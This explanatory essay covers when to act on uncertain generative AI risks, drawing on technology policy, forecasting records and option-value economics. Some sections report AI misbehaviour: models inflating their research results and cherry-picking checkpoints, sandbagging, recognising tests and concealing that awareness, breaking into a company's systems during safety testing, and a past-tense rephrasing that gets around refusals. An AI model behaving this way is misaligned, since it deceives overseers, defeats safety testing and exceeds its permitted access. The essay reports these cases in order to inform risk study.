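# Acting on generative AI risks before they are clear: early discussion, preparation and the objection that it is premature

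## What does acting before AI risks are clear mean?

Early action on AI risk is anything developers, governments or researchers do about a possible harm from generative AI before they have firm evidence of its size or likelihood. It ranges from expert meetings to bans. Such action may be misdirected, but the technology changes quickly and proof of harm comes slowly, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

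Generative AI consists of models that learn patterns from very large bodies of data and then produce text, code, images or actions on a computer. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in 2022, made such models familiar to the public. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, developers train these models by adjusting the strength of up to trillions of connections in a large network until its outputs fit the examples. The report uses the term "general-purpose AI", which covers nearly the same systems. The most capable models are called frontier models. Because developers do not write instructions for each task, they learn much of what a finished model can do only by testing it.

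### Why the evidence comes late

Studying harm takes time because researchers have to recruit people, watch them use a model, and analyze the results. The best models improve noticeably from month to month, so the findings often describe a system that few people still use. Bengio and colleagues report that early experiments on whether chatbots help novices with dangerous biology had small samples and results that soon went out of date. Some questions take much longer to answer, such as how using AI in childhood shapes adult skills, because researchers have to wait for the children to grow up.

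Testing before release reveals only some of the risks. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers tuned language models to sound warmer. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as the originals on standard tests. Such harms tend to appear after release, when people are using the models. AI companies also hold much of the existing evidence, and they often don't share their training data and some of their test results.

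### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

How much the missing evidence matters depends on what is missing. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) reserved the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. He noted that ordinary speech uses "risk" loosely for both, and most writing on AI still does. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a review of a century of environmental and health hazards, adds a third state, ignorance, in which nobody has identified some of the possible outcomes.

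Wrong medical answers from a chatbot come close to risk in the narrow sense. Bengio and colleagues report a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. The harm is familiar and anyone can count it, at least for a given model and set of questions. A biological attack by a novice with AI help is a case of uncertainty. People know roughly what a deliberate epidemic would do, but they have no series of past cases from which to estimate how often such attacks would happen.

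Examples of ignorance can be identified only in hindsight. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, a chapter of the same review, gives the example of chlorofluorocarbons, industrial chemicals that seemed inert and harmless. Before 1974, almost no one had considered that they might damage the ozone layer. A smaller example from AI is the discovery that some models with safety training refuse a harmful request but comply when the user rewrites it in the past tense. A tester who had never thought of grammar as a hazard could not have assigned a probability to this failure.

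The sensible response to a known risk is to reduce exposure, but for ignorance the European Environment Agency recommends long-term monitoring, the widest possible sources of information, and a variety of technologies so that no single surprise does too much damage. Stirling (2010), in *Keep it complex*, warns that experts under political pressure tend to turn ignorance into a known risk by attaching numbers to it, which then hide real disagreement.

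The European Environment Agency calls ignorance "institutional" when someone in society has the relevant knowledge but the people deciding do not, and "societal" when nobody has it. Institutional ignorance is much easier to fix, and it accounts for part of the evidence gap on AI. Where a developer has already run a test, disclosing the results would close the gap in days, but only research will help where no one knows how to run the test.

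### The Collingridge dilemma, the pacing problem and the evidence dilemma

The problem of when to act on a technology's risks is older than AI. Its best-known formulation comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), a technology policy blog post from Technology Liberation Front, quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time the need is clear, change has become slow and expensive.

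Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's own example, the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee smog or the trouble with leaded gasoline. Today the harms are well known, but changing the car means changing the many other things that have grown up around it. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that a widely used technology also becomes politically hard to change, because it gathers people with an interest in keeping it. Generative AI shows early signs of both problems. A small number of models already underlie applications in health care, finance and education, and Bengio and colleagues note that repairing these models after deployment disrupts the services built on them.

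Writers on technology quote this dilemma far more often than they discuss Collingridge's proposals for dealing with it. Genus and Stirling (2018) set out to correct this neglect in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Collingridge thought prediction hopeless in a technology's early years, so he advised keeping several technical options open and making decisions whose mistakes can be found quickly and undone easily. This advice applies fairly directly to AI. A company can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall an "open-weight" model, whose files anyone may download and alter. By Collingridge's standard, open release therefore calls for more confidence beforehand, though it has several benefits, especially for researchers with little money.

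Croy points out a gap in Collingridge's argument. Making a technology easier to correct costs money, and nobody can say how much to spend without some forecast of the harms, which Collingridge had declared impossible. Croy answers that foresight comes in degrees. The electric car was a new technology in 1990, but engineers could predict its effects much better than anyone could have predicted those of the car in 1908. The historical record in *Social Control of Technological Risks* supports him, because new technologies often do harm in ways that regulators already understand, such as through exhaust fumes. The same article nonetheless puts AI among the hard cases, because the name covers a loose group of abilities whose dangers depend on how people use them. Both points seem right for generative AI. Fraud, malicious software and dangerous pathogens are old problems with known mechanisms,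 but it is unclear how much AI adds to them.

The "pacing problem" is the narrower complaint that technology moves faster than law. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, use the European Union's AI Act as their example. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. The draft sorted AI systems by the danger of their uses, and foundation models, the general models on which other firms build products, did not fit any of its tiers. Negotiators had to add provisions for them midway, and the Act won approval only in March 2024. Reuel and Undheim argue that the Act might have been largely useless against those models if they had taken off after it became law.

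Even the additions soon became dated. One singles out models whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, and Bengio and colleagues point out that a threshold on training may miss these gains.

Collingridge's dilemma differs from the pacing problem, although Technology Liberation Front treats them as, in a sense, the same problem. A parliament that could pass a law in a week would have no pacing problem, but it still would not know what to put in the law.

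Bengio and colleagues combine these ideas for AI in what they call the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early on thin evidence may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed in the meantime. This version gives more weight than Collingridge's to the danger of early mistakes, because a bad rule, like a bad technology, can become too difficult to change. The *International AI Safety Report* does not recommend how to resolve the dilemma because its remit excludes policy advice.

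### Discussion, preparation and restriction

Acting early can mean discussion, preparation or restriction, although the dilemma as stated makes it sound like a single choice. Discussion means naming a possible harm, arguing about how it could come about and working out what evidence would settle the question. Preparation means building knowledge, staff, legal powers, safeguards or plans without yet limiting what anyone may develop or release. Restriction imposes such limits by delaying a system, narrowing access to it or forbidding it. If the feared harm never arrives, discussion will have wasted some time and attention, and preparation will have wasted some of the money spent on it, though often not all. Restriction will have forfeited whatever good the system would have done, which could be a great deal for a medical tool.

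AI help with biological weapons shows how the three can differ. Bengio and colleagues review the evidence up to December 2025, and it is mixed. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting laboratory procedures in virology. But making a weapon also requires equipment, controlled materials and practical skill, and some experts think these requirements still stop most novices. The most direct test is an "uplift study", which compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model. Early uplift studies found little or no effect, but a later one found that models without the relevant safeguards helped substantially. None of these studies measures weapon-making itself, because laws and treaties restrict researchers to harmless stand-in tasks.

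Discussing this danger means asking which steps in making a weapon could become easier with a chatbot's help, and what result from an uplift study should change people's minds. Even this discussion carries some risk, because some facts can do harm just by spreading. Specialists call these "information hazards", and some details have to stay within a small group.

AI companies have added safeguards before having clear evidence that their models were dangerous. In 2025 OpenAI turned on extra safeguards for two of its systems as a "precautionary approach", while conceding that it lacked definitive evidence of danger. Anthropic did much the same with its Claude Opus 4 model, after tests had neither shown nor ruled out that the model crossed the company's threshold. Both companies still released their models, with filters meant to block dangerous requests. Preparation can also happen outside AI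 companies. Firms that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and health agencies can extend disease surveillance or fund antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. Surveillance and antivirals would also be useful in a natural epidemic, even if AI never helps an attacker.

Acting early has more serious drawbacks when it means restricting AI tools, because many of the abilities that might help an attacker also help people who develop medicines. Some specialized tools, for example, design proteins or predict how a pathogen will behave. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 such tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. A government could forbid their open publication, or a developer could give access only to selected researchers, as Google DeepMind has done with its protein-design system AlphaProteo.

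A vaccine researcher can consistently support more uplift studies and compulsory screening of DNA orders while opposing any ban on open biological tools. She may think the material obstacles still hold, and she may know which of her own projects a ban would end. Someone who wants the ban can accept all her facts and answer that published files cannot be recalled, so waiting for proof means missing the only time when a limit would work. They largely agree that the danger should be taken seriously, but disagree about how much evidence is needed to justify a measure as disruptive as a ban.

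The wider debate over AI policy divides along similar lines. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Regulating Under Uncertainty* (2024) places governments' approaches on a range from laissez-faire to command and control, and warns both that governments cannot wait for complete information and that poor regulation may backfire. Four positions recur in the debate. Advocates of precaution hold that lack of proof is no reason to withhold protection from a serious harm, and they accept some restrictions based on reasonable suspicion. Others would give governments the staff, information and legal powers to act well before deciding what to limit. A third group supports research and disclosure now but wants restrictions to rest on demonstrated harm. The last group would leave most of the matter to the market and existing law, such as liability for damage, and regards much of what the others propose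 as premature.

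## How unpredictable is generative AI?

How early people have to act on an AI risk depends partly on how far ahead they can foresee it. Researchers can predict fairly accurately how much a generative AI model's average error will fall if they train it with more computing power. They have been much worse at predicting which abilities a new model will have, when a particular ability will arrive and how much harm it will cause.

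### Scaling laws and capability indices

A language model trains by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a text, and developers track its average error, called the "loss". In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of many sizes and found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add computing power, data and adjustable connections. When neither data nor model size is a limiting factor, the loss is roughly proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the computing power used for training. Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a fall of about 11%.

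Researchers call such curves "scaling laws". According to Bengio and colleagues, they have held across six orders of magnitude of model size, from small research models to systems that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI also used one to predict GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computing power, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

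Nobody has proved that the scaling curves must continue. The loss itself is also of little use to a regulator, because a model's average error on text does not show whether it can write working malware or will pay for itself. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though, as Bengio and colleagues note, it had improved about as much as the scaling laws implied.

The original curves also leave out the gains from letting a model compute for longer when it answers, which make its abilities depend partly on how much a user will spend. They don't cover more efficient training methods either, and estimates of the yearly gain from these range from twofold to sixfold. Over four years, the low estimate compounds to a factor of 16 and the high one to about 1,300.

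Broad indices of ability have also been fairly regular. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The top score has risen with each generation of models, and faster since late 2024, when developers introduced "reasoning" models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. An Epoch AI data insight of September 2026 put the recent rise at about 14 points a year. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous high of 169. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that this was above the trend but caution that it is a single data point. At 14 points a year, five points is about four months of progress, so the surprise was fairly small.

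A composite score is less useful to someone worried about a particular danger. Two models with the same score can differ on the skill that matters, and the average can rise steadily while single skills change abruptly.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued for years about whether individual skills change abruptly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and gives dozens of examples. On three-digit addition, for instance, models scored close to zero up to a certain size and then improved sharply. Someone who had tested only the smaller models would have seen no trend from which to predict the improvement.

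Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has five digits and the test gives credit only when all five are right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^5. As p rises evenly from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the test score jumps from 3% to 17% to 59%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, the leaps they examined turned into smooth curves. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, occurred under two scoring rules that give no credit for near misses.

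This is a strong argument about measurement, and it gives forecasters a quantity, p, that they can track in small models. It is less reassuring about danger, because the harsh scoring rule is often the realistic one for an attacker. A program that exploits a security flaw usually fails if one essential step is wrong, and so does a laboratory procedure. A model can therefore become useful to an attacker quite suddenly after a long period of smooth improvement. Forecasters also have to know in advance which skill to track, which is impossible for a danger nobody has thought of.

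Bengio and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable leaps in AI capabilities are, and about whether newer methods will make them easier to forecast. One of their examples fits neither side of the old dispute very well. Models became much better at adding large numbers once users told them to work step by step. This leap came from a change in the instructions, so a study of model size alone could not have predicted it.

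Much recent work tracks the length of the tasks that models can finish. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, collected 170 research and programming tasks, recorded how long each takes a human expert, and worked out the task length at which a model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. This "time horizon", which pools many skills, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In 2025 the best models had a horizon of about two and a half hours at 50% success, but only 20 to 30 minutes at 80%.

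Narrower skills still improve abruptly. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* for October 23 that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat Slay the Spire, a difficult strategy video game, to winning over 90% of runs at its basic level.

### Forecasts against outcomes

The clearest evidence about predictability comes from numerical forecasts recorded in advance. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields and others were "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record on questions about world events. Three years later the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the predictions. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI systems achieved.

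| Result that AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A forecast of 10% is not wrong just because the event happens. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for the four results gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, but this calculation assumes the results were independent. They were not, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have been too low on all four. The table therefore shows that the superforecasters repeated one large mistake and that the experts made a milder version of it.

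The same people, however, expected too much of green technology. The median superforecaster thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Over all the resolved questions, neither individual forecasters nor the group medians beat a simple rule that extends the current trend. Accuracy on these short-run questions also had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risk, so it cannot be used to judge whose long-term fears deserve more trust.

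Forecasters made a clearer error in the Forecasting Research Institute's work on biological weapons. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants thought AI would not do so until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

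The date in this forecast was wrong. The estimates of 0.3% and 1.5% may never be properly tested, because under either one, such an epidemic will almost certainly not happen in a given year. But if the experts were right about the connection, the risk grew fivefold more than five years earlier than they expected.

Forecasters have since had a chance to adjust, and they are still being surprised. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on an April and May 2026 survey of the institute's standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. It gives their predictions for METR's time horizon at 80% success, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published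 a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Extending the old trend of doubling every seven months would have led to a bigger error, because a horizon of 30 minutes in late 2025 would reach three hours only around the middle of 2027.

The surprise came even faster in mathematics. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions, each with a million-dollar prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), an early paper on the same panel, gave a forecast of a 60% chance that AI would help solve one of them by 2040. In *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), on the forecasting site Metaculus, the median of 17 forecasters was still December 2035 in mid-2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) recounts that OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. In November, Levent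 Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs.

The panel spread its 60% probability over the fifteen years to 2040, but the event happened within about one. Neither forecast was strictly wrong, because the panel's forecast covered the whole period and the Metaculus question requires an AI working independently and a paper in a peer-reviewed journal.

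Predictions about the most consequential abilities vary much more. The 2026 panel predicted the arrival of artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a modest cost. Assuming it arrives this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The experts gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

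A group of forecasters known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development, expects much faster change. They follow the evidence closely and regularly publish revised forecasts. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they barely moved their dates and felt somewhat more confident in them. Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI itself probably caused most of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called this "very unexpected" in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now think that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Previously, the most bullish member had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

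Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from different definitions, since AI could surpass AI researchers long before it surpasses every lawyer and accountant. The rest is real disagreement among well-informed people, and their track records don't show who is right. One careful group shifted its forecast by a year or more because of a single new measurement.

### Where AI has fallen short

Some forecasts have also overestimated AI's effects. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 27% of novices with AI help to complete three core laboratory tasks, but only 5.2% did. The virologists in the sample were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40%. AI had matched virologists on a written test years earlier than expected, but it helped beginners in the laboratory much less than virologists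 expected.

A second case comes from AI research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The models had never seen the human method, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but this fell to 15% after correcting for how much the method slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

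Both models then reported better results than they had achieved. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good result by chance more likely, and Fable 5 described some reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training did better but still did not match it.

This result is compatible with METR's estimate of a doubled pace, because AI can speed up research by writing code and running experiments for people who supply the ideas. But it counts against the assumption that a model good at every component of research will also be good at the whole. Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast. Other low scores have not lasted. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as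 a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index was introduced. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

The harm AI causes is harder to forecast than its abilities because harm also depends on what attackers, defenders and ordinary users do. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Yet Epoch AI data linked in *The Epoch Brief* for October 8 (Stewart, 2026) show that cyber incidents have been flat since the release of Fable 5.

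### The evaluation gap

If forecasts are poor, an alternative is to test each model when it is ready, but a model can perform differently in use than it did in tests before release. Bengio and colleagues call this difference the "evaluation gap". Performance in use can be better or worse than in the tests, so a tester cannot correct for the gap simply by adding a safety margin.

Tests sometimes make a model look more useful than it is. Test questions leak into training data, where a model can memorize the answers, and most developers neither track nor disclose this leakage. Multiple-choice questions let models take shortcuts, and test tasks tend to be tidier than real ones. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, experienced programmers believed that AI was making them faster, but it slowed them down by 19% on complex tasks. The tools in that study are now old, but people may well misjudge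 the effect of newer tools too.

Tests can also miss a dangerous ability. If a tester fails to get a model to do something, that shows only that the instructions they tried failed. Better instructions, extra software or more computing time may succeed later, as they did with adding large numbers. In experiments, some models have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call "sandbagging".

Some testers also get far less time with a model before release than they used to, while its abilities become harder to measure, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing. Tests before release therefore come too late for some dangers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, likewise warns in *Towards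 technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development.

Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, which is a newer difficulty in predicting their behavior. Testers observe a model in some situations and infer how it will act in others. That inference fails if the model behaves differently whenever it detects a test. More tests of the same type do not help, because they have the same flaw.

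Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that signs of models recognizing they were being tested rose from 1–2% in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in an experimental model. Some models searched their test environment for the program that would grade them. Covert harmful behavior increased when researchers suppressed this awareness and decreased when they inserted it. This is the most worrying part of the evidence, because it indicates that awareness makes models look safer than they are.

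Reading a model's written reasoning offers only partial protection. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites UK AISI tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, therefore argues that outside testers need access to a model's internal workings to look for awareness that the model does not disclose.

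By December 2026, models in some tests almost always suspected that they were being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 whose reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment test in 96% of cases. This figure means little without knowing how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use, because a model that suspects one everywhere might behave just as well in both settings. The danger is a model that can tell tests from ordinary use, as Opus 4.6 largely could. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

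### Which kinds of unpredictability affect when to act

Unexpected advances in AI matter more for measures that take a long time to go from decision to effect. The EU's AI Act took almost three years to get from proposal to approval. AI matched the best virologists on the troubleshooting test more than five years before most experts thought it would. A government that had timed legislation to the experts' forecasts would have been badly late. The same forecasting error has little effect on a company that can switch on a filter within days, as long as it notices the new ability promptly.

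Noticing a risk depends on tests, so the evaluation gap also affects when to act. People who postpone a decision usually expect to know more later. If models keep getting better at recognizing tests, some of the later evidence will be less reliable than the evidence available now. That weakens the case for waiting and is a reason to start early on better testing methods, which take years to develop.

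Doubt about whether an ability will lead to harm should affect how strong a measure is more than when work begins. The virology result was a good reason to study the danger at once, but the laboratory result was a reason to hesitate before banning anything because of a test score. Some doubts hardly affect present choices. For example, whether DNA suppliers should screen this year's orders doesn't depend on whether general intelligence arrives in 2047 or 2050.

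Some developments in generative AI are regular enough to plan around. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model in cybersecurity performs about as well as the top closed models did six to seven months earlier. When a closed model first shows a dangerous hacking skill, defenders can therefore expect roughly half a year before anyone can download a similar model. Browser makers could use that time to get security fixes to users faster, but it is probably too short for a legislature to draft a bill unless it has already started.

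## When does uncertainty favour acting early?

Uncertainty about a technology's harms can be a reason to hold back, to go ahead, or to prepare while others go ahead. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s, first for land development and pollution and more recently for generative AI. Their answers depend mostly on whether people can undo a decision and how they will find out about the harm, but also on how long it takes to prepare a remedy.

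### Irreversibility and option value

Suppose a government must decide whether a company may build in a wild valley. The project would make money, but biologists may later find that the valley's plants have medical uses. The government can refuse now and still agree next year, but once the company builds, nobody can restore the valley. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that the usual comparison of expected costs and benefits is biased toward building in such cases. It uses today's best guess about the plants and leaves out the value of being able to decide later with better knowledge. Building removes that option, so the option's value is one of the costs of building. The French economist Claude Henry reached the same conclusion in the same year.

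Economists call this value "option value", or more precisely "quasi-option value". According to the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, it arises only when uncertainty and irreversibility combine with an opportunity to learn more.

Whether to wait also depends on what would be lost by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that the overall advantage of waiting can be negative, even though option value never is. If the valley project would bring large profits at once, building now may be right even though it is irreversible.

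### A two-period example

An example with invented numbers shows how much irreversibility matters. Suppose a country can use a new AI system for two periods. The system has a 90% chance of being safe and a 10% chance of being harmful. With full use, the country gains 10 per period if the system is safe and loses 60 per period if it is harmful. Everyone learns which it is at the end of the first period, whether or not anyone has used the system. The country gives both periods equal weight and wants the best result on average.

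While nobody knows whether the system is safe, a period of full use is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 9 − 6 = 3 on average. Once this is known, a country that is free to choose will use the system only if it is safe, so a period is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average.

| Choice in the first period | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full use, irreversible | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| No use | 0 | 9 | 9 |
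| Full use, reversible | 3 | 9 | 12 |

If use is irreversible, the country should wait. By waiting, it gives up a gain of 3 in the first period but avoids a 10% chance of losing 60 in the second, an expected loss of 6. This 6 is the option value, and the overall advantage of waiting is 6 − 3 = 3. A planner who forgot that news was coming would value the second period at 3 whether or not the country waited, and would wrongly prefer to start at once for a total of 3 + 3 = 6.

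If use is reversible, the country should start immediately. The odds and possible harm are the same as before, and the advice changes only because the country can stop if it learns the system is harmful.

Even irreversible use can be the right choice if harm is unlikely enough. If p is the chance of harm, waiting is worth 10(1 − p) and irreversible use is worth 2 × [10(1 − p) − 60p]. Waiting is better when 120p exceeds 10(1 − p), which happens when p is above 1/13, or about 7.7%. If the harm were ten times as large, the threshold would fall to about 0.8%. People who agree on the odds can therefore disagree about waiting if they have harms of different sizes in mind.

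### Whether better information later justifies precaution now

The example treats a loss of 60 as six times as important as a gain of 10. Most people are more averse to risk than this implies, and many harms build up gradually with use. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, worked out what this means for a product whose accumulated use may do damage later, as carbon dioxide does. They compared two societies that face the same risk, but in only one of them will scientists learn more about the damage before the second period. They asked whether that society should use less of the product today.

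The prospect of learning affects today's choice in two opposite ways. A society that expects better information can postpone its sacrifices until it can match them to the real danger. It also expects to be better off on average, so it has less need to save for the future. But its future exposure to the product will now depend on what scientists find, which makes the future less predictable, so a prudent society keeps more in reserve.

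Which effect is stronger depends on how well-being v rises with consumption. Economists measure risk aversion as A = −v″/v′ and prudence, the tendency to save more when the future becomes riskier, as P = −v‴/v″. Gollier and colleagues proved that better information later justifies more precaution now only if P > 2A. In a common family of formulas for well-being, A = γ/x and P = (γ + 1)/x, where x is consumption and γ measures how strongly people dislike proportional risks. The condition then reduces to γ < 1.

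This condition is hard to meet. Gollier and colleagues report that statistical estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, and that a value of about 30 would be needed to explain the high returns on shares. For most of that range, expecting better science is a reason to use more of the product today.

Irreversibility favours more precaution. In a numerical example with γ = 0.5, the prospect of fairly good information cut first-period use from 10 to 4. When society also could not remove the accumulated product faster than it decayed, use fell below 2. With γ = 2, the two effects opposed each other, so first-period use could rise or fall.

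Economists disagree about how much this weakens the case for precaution. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue that the condition on prudence is sufficient but not necessary, so precaution may be right even where the condition fails. They consider true exceptions rare. In *Option Value and Precaution*, Gollier and Treich still conclude that the argument from irreversibility has a weak economic basis, because other effects can outweigh it.

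Both sides accept Arrow and Fisher's result for all-or-nothing choices, but they disagree about choices of degree, such as how much carbon dioxide to emit. Publishing the files of an open-weight model is close to an all-or-nothing choice, because a developer either publishes them or doesn't, and cannot take them back. People's growing reliance on chatbots is more like carbon dioxide emissions, which accumulate, so the argument from irreversibility is less secure there.

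### Gradual adoption while waiting for news

An economy rarely faces an all-or-nothing choice about a new technology, because some sectors can adopt it before others. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) built an economic model of this process with generative AI in mind. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses in many sectors (a "disaster"), in which case some sectors that have switched cannot switch back.

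People in this model learn only by waiting. Every year without a disaster makes them a little more confident that none is coming, however many sectors have adopted the technology. The best policy is therefore to adopt it gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage and adding others as confidence grows. Adoption starts slowly and speeds up once a disaster looks unlikely.

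In the 2023 working-paper version's numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The odds of a disaster shrink by about 5% with each year that passes without one, so the 20% chance falls to about 8% after 20 such years and about 3% after 40. Half of the sectors that have switched to the new technology would be unable to switch back. If the old technology grows by 2% a year, full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if the new one grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

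In the model, a more promising technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. Damage is proportional to the technology's power, so a technology that improves faster also becomes dangerous faster. Fast growth also puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses only a small share of them.

The second reason depends heavily on how the model discounts the future. The example discounts future output by 4% a year, and as the new technology's growth rate approaches 4%, the best rate of adoption falls almost to zero. The loss from a few years' delay then seems tiny compared with an almost infinite future benefit. Few governments would accept that reasoning, so the figures of 40 and 60 years are better read as an illustration than as advice. The result also holds only if the damage is large compared with the gains, and in the early years faster growth can justify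 faster adoption.

A more robust finding is that companies left to themselves adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but the government would need to know in detail the damage in each one. A simpler measure is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date. In the model, some version of this restriction is always better than no rule.

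### When only use reveals the harm

All of this assumes that people will learn the truth whether or not anyone uses the technology, but sometimes they have to use it to find out. Fisher and Hanemann contrast an offshore oil field, where a company has to drill to find out whether there is oil, with wild plants, whose medical value biologists can study without clearing the land. They thought people usually learn about environmental damage through research.

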